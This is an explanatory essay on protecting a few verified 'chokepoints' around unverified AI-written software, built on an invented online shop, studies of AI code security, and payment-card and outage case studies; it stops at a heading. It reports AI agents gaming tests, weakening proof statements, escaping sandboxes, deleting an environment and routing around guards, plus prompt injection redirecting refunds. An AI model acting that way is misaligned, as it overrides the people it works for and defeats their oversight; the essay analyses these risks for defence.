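# Protecting critical chokepoints when the surrounding software cannot be trusted

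## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

Chokepoint protection is an approach to computer security for systems whose software nobody has fully checked. Its proponents would leave most of the code unverified and focus on checking the few components that guard dangerous operations, such as the login system, the code that moves money, and the controls on who can reach the servers. If this works, the rest of the software can be wrong, or even hostile, without grave consequences. The main ideas date from research on shared computers in the 1970s, but the approach has gained interest because AI models now write software faster than people can read it.

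### Why checking has to be rationed

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled within a year and that review became a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic that developers were overstretched and skimmed many changes. According to Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, the company's teams write 70–90% of their code with the help of its own coding tool.

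Other firms report similar strain. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. In addition, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the numbers deserve some caution. *Agentic Code Review* reports similar findings from another vendor, Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. The median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes that were merged with no review rose by 31.3%, although nobody had decided to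 stop reviewing.

Reviewers who cannot read everything start choosing what to read closely. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners, one of whom estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. The same practitioner accepted that a short-lived design prototype may not need to be understood line by line, but said that a database migration requires understanding every statement. Five interviews cannot establish how common this selective review is, but the proposal amounts to building it into the architecture. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security auditing firm SRLabs gives a reason to think that the dangerous parts are few. It places most security flaws where systems enforce policy, such as authentication, user entitlements and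 the movement of money, though it offers no counts. For changes in those areas, it wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output.

Easier verification would weaken the case for rationing, and verification is getting easier. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) proposes that AI should prove its own code correct, with a program of a few thousand lines checking every step of the proof. An AI agent has already rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a collection of security software, and a theorem prover confirmed 49,280 separate statements about it. These results weaken the claim that most AI-written code must stay unverified. But a proof shows only that code matches a specification, a precise statement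 of what the code should do. Compression has a clear published standard to work from, which most business software lacks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), another project in which AI agents produced verified programs, found that once machines check the code and the proofs, assurance depends mainly on the specifications, which nobody can prove adequate. People still have to judge what the software should do, and that judgment is as scarce as before.

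### The basic terms, in an invented shop

Suppose an online shop runs on 400,000 lines of code. AI wrote nearly all of it, and nobody has established that it is correct. This code is the unverified layer, and it handles the catalog, search page, baskets and customer emails. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read it once, and by then AI would have rewritten much of it.

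A few things in the shop are more dangerous than the rest. A high-stakes operation is one that causes grave or irreversible harm if it goes wrong once or a few times. A chokepoint is a component that should receive every request for such an operation and can refuse it. The shop has three:

- the login, which establishes who is a customer and who is staff;
- the payment gate, a separate program of 5,000 lines that makes every charge and refund;
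- the control on access to the production servers, the machines that run the live shop and hold its customers' data.

At the same reading speed, reading the payment gate's code takes 25 hours. AI may have written the gate too, but unlike the rest of the software, the gate is something the shop has time to check.

A privilege is a permission to do something, such as read customer addresses or issue a refund. Under the principle of least privilege, each program and person has only the permissions needed for the task. The shop's search page, for example, can read product descriptions but not addresses. The same principle should apply to the shop's AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. One agent answers customers who want refunds, and another repairs faulty code. The repair agent works in a sandbox,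 an isolated environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. The sandbox contains a copy of the shop's code and some made-up orders, and has no connection to the live servers.

The last term, the trusted computing base, is the easiest to underestimate. It is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. If the rule is that no refund may exceed what the customer paid, the trusted computing base includes the payment gate, the operating system beneath it, the database that records the payment, the processor, and whatever stops other programs from tampering with the gate. The shop can inspect the 5,000 lines in a week, but it trusts its suppliers for the rest.

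### A small core among unreliable parts

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all ended in unauthorized access. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. These include least privilege and keeping protection mechanisms small and simple. The proposal still relies on their reason for keeping mechanisms small, which is that ordinary use does not reveal a missing check. The shop's honest customers never try to claim a refund on a stranger's order, so a flaw that permits it can go unnoticed for years. Someone has to look for it line by line, which is feasible only in a small program. Least privilege also reduces the auditing work, because it cuts the number of programs an auditor must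 examine when a question of misuse comes up.

Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms may create false confidence in the system as a whole, because a secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use and nobody can easily show that they have anticipated every threat.

*Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), an essay on the blockchain Ethereum, is the nearest modern statement of the proposal. Buterin expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges. The edges run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need, and their faults are tolerable where the damage is minor. Developers keep the core small, try to shrink it further, and use the gains from AI to make it more secure. Buterin's candidates for such cores include an operating system's kernel and Ethereum itself.

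Small working examples exist. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a network driver that researchers built with AI assistance and left unverified, relying on the operating-system kernel seL4 to confine it to its own compartment. This works only if the compartments are laid out correctly. AI also helped write the layout, and the paper lists its correctness as an assumption.

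### The argument and its five premises

The proposal's conclusion is that the unverified layer cannot cause grave harm, however bad its code is. This follows only if five premises hold.

1. The high-stakes operations can be listed, and what is left cannot add up to grave harm. If this is false, the harm arrives where there is no guard. One wrongly priced kettle is a nuisance. A pricing fault that sells ten thousand kettles at a loss overnight could close the shop, though no single sale was a high-stakes operation. Buterin describes a similar trap in mathematical proofs about software: developers decide that only one part needs a proof, and then serious flaws turn up in another.

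2. Every path to a high-stakes operation passes a check, and continues to as the software changes. Suppose the repair agent, under instructions to speed up refunds, writes a nightly script that deals with the bank directly. The payment gate still works perfectly and no longer protects anything. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Engineers call a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify a reference monitor.

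3. Untrusted code holds no more authority than its task needs. If the program that compiles the monthly sales report runs with an administrator's permissions, a mistake in it can erase the order history, and the payment gate never comes into play. Surplus permissions also wreck the economy of the plan, because every program that could do grave harm joins the set that someone has to verify. One tool for granting narrow authority is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it in stated ways.

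4. The check withstands attack. Concentrating the protection concentrates the possible loss, and a single flaw in the payment gate exposes every customer's money at once. Buterin accepts the same consequence: if the secure core fails, everything fails. The gate must cope with any request that 400,000 lines of unchecked code could produce, including requests that no honest programmer would think of sending.

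5. The check can tell a proper request from an improper one although untrusted software sends it. A request for a refund reaches the gate from a customer's valid session, in the right format, for less than the customer paid. Perhaps the customer asked for it. Perhaps the refund agent misread a complaint about a late parcel. If the two requests look identical, a flawless gate pays out on both. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

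The argument depends on all five premises being true, so it is less certain than any one of them. An engineer who is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only 59% sure of all five.

The five premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test, and sometimes prove, that requests cannot bypass the gate, that a program's permissions are narrow and that the gate rejects malformed input. Such tests cannot settle whether the shop has listed the right dangers or what makes a refund proper, because those questions depend on what people intend. Buterin points out that formal verification can compare a program only with a written version of a human intention, not with the intention itself.

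### Treating the model itself as untrusted

An AI agent puts an unpredictable component inside the running system, where it makes requests of its own. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI, EmbraceTheRed and three American universities extend the older reasoning to this case. They argue that developers must treat the model that powers an agent as an untrusted component and enforce the security rules in the system around it. The rules should hold whether the model is well behaved, open to manipulation or secretly sabotaged. In the shop, then, telling the refund agent never to overpay does not count as protection. The payment gate has to block the overpayment, even if the agent attacks the gate itself.

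The researchers argue against relying on the model because persistent attackers have kept getting past training meant to make models resist prompt injection, as they did with earlier defenses for image-recognition models. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a complaint to the shop might contain a line directing the refund to someone else's account. The researchers still value robust models, which reduce the load on the other defenses, but they are wary of using a second model as the guard because nobody can state precisely what it will allow.

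The researchers analyze eleven real attacks on AI products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and match each to the security principles it violated. By their count, excessive permissions played a part in six attacks and an incomplete check in three. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have gone. This is a problem for a defense built from gates, because a gate controls whether a program may have a piece of data but not what the program then does with it. The refund agent could read a customer's address with permission and then paste it into an email to a stranger. The researchers therefore want labels that follow data through a system and restrict where it may go, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to carry such labels precisely through a language model. Their analysis is also retrospective. They argue that the principles could have prevented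 these attacks, but they do not report testing a rebuilt product against the same attacks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the written policy is right, the trusted computing base works and every request is checked. Enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people wanted, and the paper calls this an open problem. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, whereas an agent receives its task in everyday language and discovers what it needs as it works. The paper does not try to stop models from deceiving or inventing facts, and it does not address existential risk. Its case studies concern outside attackers, although the researchers want the same rules to apply when a model errs or pursues its own aims.

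The paper also addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any confinement, as agents did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It replies that the confinement there violated the principles, so its failure does not discredit them. This reply is fair but limited, because a defender of the principles could claim after any escape that they had been violated. The paper also grants that complete implementations are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

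## Ways in which AI-generated software can be untrustworthy

The unverified layer can send a chokepoint a bad request for different reasons. Its code may contain ordinary mistakes. An outsider may have corrupted it through prompt injection or by poisoning a package (software that other programs import). Or the AI agent that writes or runs the software may pursue something its users did not ask for. In the shop, a refund on a stranger's order could reach the payment gate because the refund page mixes up two order numbers, because a thief has altered the page, or because the refund agent gets through complaints fastest by paying everyone. The gate is most likely to stop the bad refund when a mix-up caused it, and least likely when the agent did.

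### How often AI-written code is flawed

The security-testing company Veracode found security flaws in 45% of the AI-generated code it tested for its *GenAI Code Security Report*, first released in July 2025. It gave more than 100 models 80 short tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. Each task was a function with a gap and a comment that described what the missing code should do but did not mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checked the completed code for one of four types of flaw. Veracode picked gaps that could be filled safely or unsafely, so the figure measures how often models took the unsafe option in such places. It does not measure how much AI-generated code is insecure overall, although people often cite it that way. Veracode did not test whether the code worked, and none of its research questions concerned how often human programmers would make the same choice.

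*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test and found worse results. It started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six AI agents write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a source directory, and the instructions again did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the agent, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. Each task was based on a mistake that developers had already made, and the researchers favored difficult cases, so the results are weak evidence about the security of typical AI-generated code.

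In its tests, the agents did best on memory errors, where the missing check belongs beside the code they were writing, and 34.3% of those attempts were working and secure. The rate fell to 18.3% when security depended on a rule about who may do what, and to 0.7% when it depended on which data to withhold. Nobody had told the agents these rules, and they rarely supplied them. This gives some support to chokepoints, because a payment gate can apply a rule about who may receive a refund even if the refund page omits it. But no single gate can control what every page of the shop may reveal.

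Agents write more secure code when asked to. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence requesting code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Three improved by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models do better. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average pass rate at 56%, compared with 55% in the first report. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) found clearer progress. It compared 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, with 100 attempts at each, and ran every program against a test attack instead of scanning its text. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. Still, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini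 3.1 Pro's worked but failed the security test. Upgrades can also bring flaws back. GPT-4o never made one kind of memory error in these tests, but OpenAI's newest models do.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from Veracode's choice of flaws. Two of its four types are log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a system's records, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Models passed only 12% and 15% of those tasks in the 2026 report, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two types. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that nearly every model, old or new, fails to prevent log injection. Because Veracode's average gives so much weight to these two types, it will not change much when models improve on other flaws.

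### The comparison with human programmers

None of these results shows that people write safer code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects and had three AI models write a new version of each from its description. A scanner then searched all the versions for security weaknesses.

| Language | Human functions with a finding | AI functions with a finding, by model |
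|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

The AI versions did worse than the human code in Python and Java. In C the totals were close, but the human code had more high-severity findings than any model's. The rates are far below 45% because most of these functions are ordinary code, not chosen for being prone to mistakes. The models are old and include GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 functions they had selected as prone to problems, and the scanner flagged about a third of its answers.

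Evidence from real projects is more favorable to AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied changes that coding agents and people submitted to public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Among the 8,933 submissions whose code Kraishan could analyze, 2.9% of the agents' contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of the humans'. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug. The last change before the fix came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. Neither result is conclusive, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and may give it the easier ones. Kraishan's method also relies on matching patterns in text, so it can detect a password left in the code but not a missing permission check, the kind of omission that Wu and colleagues often found.

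If the shop's 400,000 lines had the lowest rate of any AI model for Python, and functions as short as that model's, about 3,200 functions would have a security finding. At the human rate, and with the longer functions people write, about 1,700 would. Many of these findings may be harmless, but in either case the shop has no time to find out which, so the proposal does not depend on AI writing worse code than people.

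### Accidents and attackers at the payment gate

An imperfect check can still stop nearly all accidents. Suppose the payment gate has a flaw that makes it approve a refund to the wrong person when the request has one rare combination of details. By chance, one faulty request in ten million has that combination. If a bug on the refund page garbles 1,000 requests a day, the gate will let one through every 10,000 days on average, or about once in 27 years, and the money will go to a random customer who may well report it.

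An attacker can look for the rare combination that gets a bad request past the gate, either by studying the gate or by having an AI model search for it. Once one such request succeeds, the attacker can repeat it, sending the money to an account of their choosing. The gate's error rate over random requests is therefore almost useless for judging its security against attackers. That security depends on whether any bad request can pass and how much work it takes to find one.

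The reassuring calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, and AI mistakes often aren't. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, all six agents failed on 56% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, that share would have been about 24%, the product of their individual failure rates. A second model can still catch some of the first one's errors, since at least one agent succeeded on 44% of tasks while the best agent alone succeeded on 25.1%. But it catches far fewer than it would if failures were independent.

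Agents also copy mistakes from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' work on the same task in two versions of real C and C++ projects that differed only in the security of some similar code elsewhere. With the less secure version, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The drop was much smaller, 3.4 points, when agents built a new web application beside insecure ones rather than on its own. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. When asked to review their own flawed code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they had often reproduced mistakes they could recognize.

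As the repair agent extends the shop's refund code, it could repeat one missing ownership check in forty places. If an agent then models the payment gate on that code, the gate may lack the same check. It would then let the faulty requests through, and the shop could not count on 27 years going by before the first one.

### Corruption from outside, and agents with other aims

Sun and colleagues did not test deliberate sabotage, but they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable code would exploit the same copying. Attackers already plant code in packages. In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that a self-replicating program had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and was searching for credentials such as keys to cloud services. Stolen credentials are a particular problem for this proposal because they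 can let an attacker bypass the chokepoint. If a developer's laptop holds the key to the shop's bank account, a thief who copies the key can move money without going through the payment gate.

Prompt injection can succeed even if all the shop's code is correct. A refund agent hijacked this way still sends its request from its usual account, so the gate needs other evidence that the customer is owed the money.

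An agent can also depart from its users' wishes with no attacker involved. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, which left the database useless even though the tests passed. Agents have also escaped their developers' confinement, as in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

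An agent like this is harder to guard against than a thief because it already has inside access. The repair agent has a copy of the payment gate's code in its sandbox, whereas a thief would have to work out how the gate behaves. The shop may even ask the agent to maintain the gate. Without being malicious, the agent will still look for a way around the gate if it treats a refusal as one more obstacle to finishing its task. This is the same kind of search an attacker would make, but the agent has legitimate permissions.

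### Could AI verify the whole layer instead?

The case for chokepoints would weaken if AI could prove all the shop's software correct, and progress has been quick. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs produced in this work, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, as 180 million lines. People already use these libraries, so the result is more relevant to ordinary software than proofs about a program rewritten to suit a prover. Because the proofs concern the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler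 (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler. The researchers gave guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the formal proof.

Complete applications are further behind. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site with a server, a database and web pages, written entirely in Lean, a language that can also check proofs. This work has produced roughly nothing closer to the shop. The site passes the official tests, but its developer proved only a few things about it and calls it "somewhat" ready for production.

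Writing the specification remains the harder part. Some properties, such as never reading memory that belongs to something else, mean the same thing in nearly every program, so one definition works for thousands of libraries. A shop's refund rules, however, are specific to that shop. Suppose the specification says that no refund may exceed what the customer paid, and AI proves that the code obeys it. A customer buys a kettle for $80 and requests an $80 refund twice. The shop pays both and loses $80, yet the proof still holds because neither refund exceeds $80. The owner meant that the total refunded on an order may not exceed the payment.

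AI can write specifications too, but it often gets them wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus of the verification firm Runtime Verification, collects several examples. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the textbook description of the method Etcd uses. This description passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the program.

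A subtler failure is that a model can make a false statement provable by adding an impossible assumption. Researchers asked a model to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a software specification could guarantee safe refunds only under conditions that never occur. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells expertise in this area, point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

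The proof checker can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. The post still treats Lean proofs as valuable evidence, but it recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-generated ones.

Even if proofs were easy to produce, the shop would have to choose which specifications to check closely. Its owner could read a few pages of rules for the payment gate and notice the problem with repeated refunds. The rules for the catalog, search page, baskets and emails would be much longer, and AI would probably write most of them.

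Suppose AI proved that all of the shop's software met correct specifications. Most ordinary mistakes would disappear, and a poisoned package would fail its proof unless the attacker could also change the specification. But the refund agent would still read complaints and request refunds from the gate. A proof about the shop's code does not establish whether a customer's parcel arrived late or whether the agent will judge the complaint fairly.

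## Separating high-stakes operations from low-stakes ones

The proposal's first premise is that the shop can list its dangerous operations and that everything else stays harmless, even in total.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only its average behavior over a long time matters. That time must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so that they can correct bad behavior before it causes irreversible harm. Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate one research problem, finding a good objective to train an AI on, and did not expect the assumption to hold in practice. The proposal needs a similar assumption to hold for the entire unverified layer.

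To state the definition mathematically, let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before a correction takes effect. The damage in the meantime is at most ρk, and the stakes are low when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano's goal is that over T decisions, the total loss relative to a well-aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T. Four times as many decisions would then only double the bound, so the average loss per decision would shrink as the system learned from its mistakes, whereas software that nobody corrects can lose the same amount every day.

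For ordinary software, repair takes the place of retraining. Suppose a fault in the shop's pricing code sells a kettle for $30 less than it cost, and customers buy 400 an hour. If a clerk notices within an hour, the shop loses up to $12,000. If nobody notices for 60 hours over a weekend, it loses $720,000. Whether pricing is low-stakes therefore depends on the whole shop, including its staff and alarms, not just the pricing code. Pricing can become high-stakes without any change to that code if the shop drops its hourly sales check or the repair agent gains permission to edit the alarms. Christiano attaches a similar condition to AI systems, which must be unable to corrupt their own training quickly.

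### Sorting the difficult components

Four criteria help separate high-stakes operations from low-stakes ones: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people or machines it would affect, and how soon someone would notice. Severity and reach determine how much harm one bad decision does. Speed of detection determines how many more bad decisions follow, and reversibility determines how much of the harm the organization can undo.

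These criteria work well for a product photo or a large refund. They are harder to apply to a component that does routine work but could reach something dangerous if it were faulty or hostile.

| Component | Ordinary job | Possible grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | Emails a link to someone who forgot a password | A stranger takes over a customer's or administrator's account |
| Logs | Record what the software did | They fill up with card numbers that nobody meant to store |
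| Build scripts | Turn source code into the running program | They alter the payment gate after its reviewers have read it |
| Package cache | Keeps copies of other people's software | It supplies altered code to every program that imports it |
| Page around the payment form | Shows the basket and the form | It copies card numbers as customers type them |

Password reset decides who can log in, so it belongs inside the login chokepoint even though it looks like a minor convenience. The possible damage depends on whose password is reset, and the shop may be slow to notice because the intruder's session looks like any other. Build scripts can make the 25 hours the shop spent reading its payment gate's code useless. A package cache's network connections are a risk as well as its contents. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a package proxy became a way out of the sandbox.

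The payment-card industry uses a stricter test that deals with all five. *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), from the PCI Security Standards Council, advises businesses to start by assuming that every system is in scope for PCI DSS, the Council's security standard for businesses that handle card payments. A system can leave the scope if it is isolated well enough that even an attacker with administrator control over it could not affect the security of card data. Servers that store audit logs, distribute software patches or manage logins therefore stay in scope, even if they never handle a card number.

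By this test, the shop can leave a component in the unverified layer only if a hostile version of it could not cause grave harm. As most shops build them, all five components in the table would fail. Redesigning the system can sometimes allow a component to pass. If the shop builds the payment gate on a separate machine, using separate copies of packages, the ordinary build scripts and package cache can no longer alter the gate.

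### The boundary around card data

Merchants have tried for many years to separate high-stakes systems from low-stakes ones. In 2012, in *How do I reduce the scope of a PCI DSS assessment?*, the PCI Security Standards Council strongly recommended isolating the systems that handle card data from the rest of a company's network, which can shrink the area assessors examine. It also told merchants to keep card data in as few places as possible, even if that meant reworking long-standing business practices. By 2017 it was warning that attackers commonly break into systems a merchant has declared out of scope and move from there to the card data.

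Many merchants went further and let a payment company supply the form where customers type their card number. The form sits in a frame, a window inside the merchant's page. In 2016 the Council said in *How is the payment page determined for SAQ A merchants using iframe?* that elements outside the frame were not part of the payment page if they had nothing to do with capturing card data. A merchant could have such elements and still qualify for a self-assessment questionnaire meant for businesses that outsource all their card handling.

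The British Airways breach of 2018 showed how much data a script on a web page could steal. An attacker altered a script on the airline's website, and for 15 days the site sent the attacker a copy of customers' card details while their bookings went through as normal. The airline stopped the theft within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the airline £20 million. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the attacker may have accessed the personal data of about 430,000 people during the whole intrusion.

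This breach is only partial evidence that the boundary was in the wrong place, because the problem was partly that the airline had not guarded something the existing rules covered. As the ICO pointed out, PCI DSS required merchants to check critical files for unauthorized changes at least once a week, and the airline could not identify any measure it had for detecting such changes to its website. A weekly check that covered the script could have ended the theft in about half the time.

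Version 4 of the standard, released in March 2022, requires merchants to authorize every script on a payment page, record why each is necessary, make sure nobody has tampered with it, and check for changes, normally at least weekly. These rules became mandatory on March 31, 2025. In the podcast *Coffee with the Council* (2025), the Council's Lauren Holloway explained that such thefts had increased as merchants came to rely on more scripts from outside companies.

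The Council now also counts the page around an embedded payment form as in scope. *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains that any script running on a page may be able to read the card data that customers enter there. This matters most for single-page applications, which the browser loads once and then modifies as the customer moves around. Scripts from the catalog can still be running when the payment form appears, so the rules cover every view that could affect the form. If 60,000 lines of the shop's code run in the customer's browser as one such application, the shop would have to spend 300 hours reading them at 200 lines an hour, on top of the 25 hours it spends on the payment gate.

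The boundary has moved in both directions. After small merchants told the Council that the script rules were hard to implement, it removed them from the questionnaire for businesses that outsource their card handling. These merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks that could affect its e-commerce systems. They can meet this requirement, which sounds broader than the original rules, with an assurance from the payment company if they have followed its instructions. The Council's 2025 guidance is inconsistent about merchants that send customers to a payment company's own website. One passage applies the rules to scripts that perform the redirection, and another exempts merchants that redirect in this way.

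A boundary that keeps widening is a serious problem for the proposal. Each extension means that people were relying on an incomplete list, and after enough extensions reviewers would have to check the whole shop again. But the payment-card case is also somewhat encouraging. *Why You Need to Know About PCI Requirements 6.4.3 & 11.6.1* reports on more than 2,000 investigations of online shops by SecurityMetrics, a company that sells security assessments to merchants. In every case of card skimming it found, the failure was on the merchant's own page, not in a malicious script on the payment company's page. The shops it investigates may not be typical, but the finding suggests that isolating the payment pages protected them and that thieves used the pages beside them instead.

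A shop can also reduce the amount of code that can interfere with its payment form, and this does not require reading more code. If its website loads each page from scratch, scripts from the catalog stop running before the payment form appears, and typically only the page containing the form is in scope for the script rules. The shop can also put advertising scripts in their own isolated frames. Some risk remains, because a hostile page could display a false payment form before the real one.

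Someone still has to repeat the exercise as the software changes. The standard requires businesses to confirm their scope at least once a year, and the Council has since published *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures*, which covers cloud services and zero-trust networks. A yearly check is too infrequent for code that changes as fast as the shop's. The first premise is more plausible if every new component is treated as high-stakes until someone shows that it isn't.

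### Small losses that add up

A shop that correctly lists its dangerous operations can still be vulnerable if it judges each operation separately. Suppose the payment gate blocks any refund above $200, and the shop takes 10,000 paid orders of at least $200 each day. A thief who controls the refund agent can request a $200 refund on every order. Each request is within the limit, so the gate approves them all, and the shop loses $2 million in a day.

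The gate can also limit the total refunded each day. If genuine refunds come to about $20,000 a day, a daily limit of $40,000 leaves room for busy days and reduces the worst daily loss by 98%. The gate has to keep the running total itself, since a hostile program could falsify a total kept in the unverified layer. This makes the gate more complicated, because it has to store a record of what it has paid and recover the total correctly after a crash. The limit also lets the thief block every genuine refund until the next day by using up the $40,000 early.

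A patient thief can stay below the daily limit. Fifty false refunds of $200 add $10,000 a day, which brings the daily total to only $30,000, and the thief collects $3.65 million in a year. The limit slows the loss, but the loss continues until someone finds the false refunds.

Christiano has the same worry about AI systems in a world of low-stakes decisions. Even if safeguards make every large change slow, conditions can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. Under the enforcement policy that the ICO applied to British Airways, low levels of harm to each of many people may also together justify a sanction.

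Limits on totals work best when the shop can count the harm. It can count dollars and the number of customer addresses a program reads in an hour. It has no similar count of customers who bought the wrong kettle because an AI-written description misled them. The shop may learn of that problem only from returns and complaints, after the harm has spread.

### Leaks and outages

A gate cannot prevent harm that involves no request for it to refuse. The British Airways attacker also found card details in the airline's log files. Someone had left a testing feature on by mistake when the system went live, and it had been writing card details to the logs since December 2015. By July 2018, the details of about 108,000 cards were available to the attacker. Even a perfect payment gate would not have protected them, because the logs recorded transactions that had already taken place.

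The airline deleted these logs after 95 days, which kept the loss from being much larger. If the feature recorded cards at a steady rate, logs going back to December 2015 would have held about ten times as many cards, and logs kept for only a week would have held roughly 8,000. Deleting old data limits accumulated harm much as a cap on refunds does, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

Outages can also happen without anyone requesting a high-stakes operation. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update was available for 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organizations.

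CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One part expected 21 inputs, but the other supplied only 20. This did no harm for more than four months because no update used the last input. The July 19 update did use it, so Falcon tried to read a value that was not there, and Windows crashed. The program CrowdStrike used to check updates before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty update.

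CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software cautiously. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), they went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not apply this process to the July 19 update, which it classed as configuration data, not code. That classification was accurate but a poor guide to the stakes, because Falcon ran deep enough in Windows that a bad configuration file could crash the whole computer.

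AI agents can cause outages too, though the responsibility is often disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI, and said the disruption was limited to one service in one region. By Amazon's account, the failure relates more to the third premise, about excess authority.

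### Slower releases and independent records

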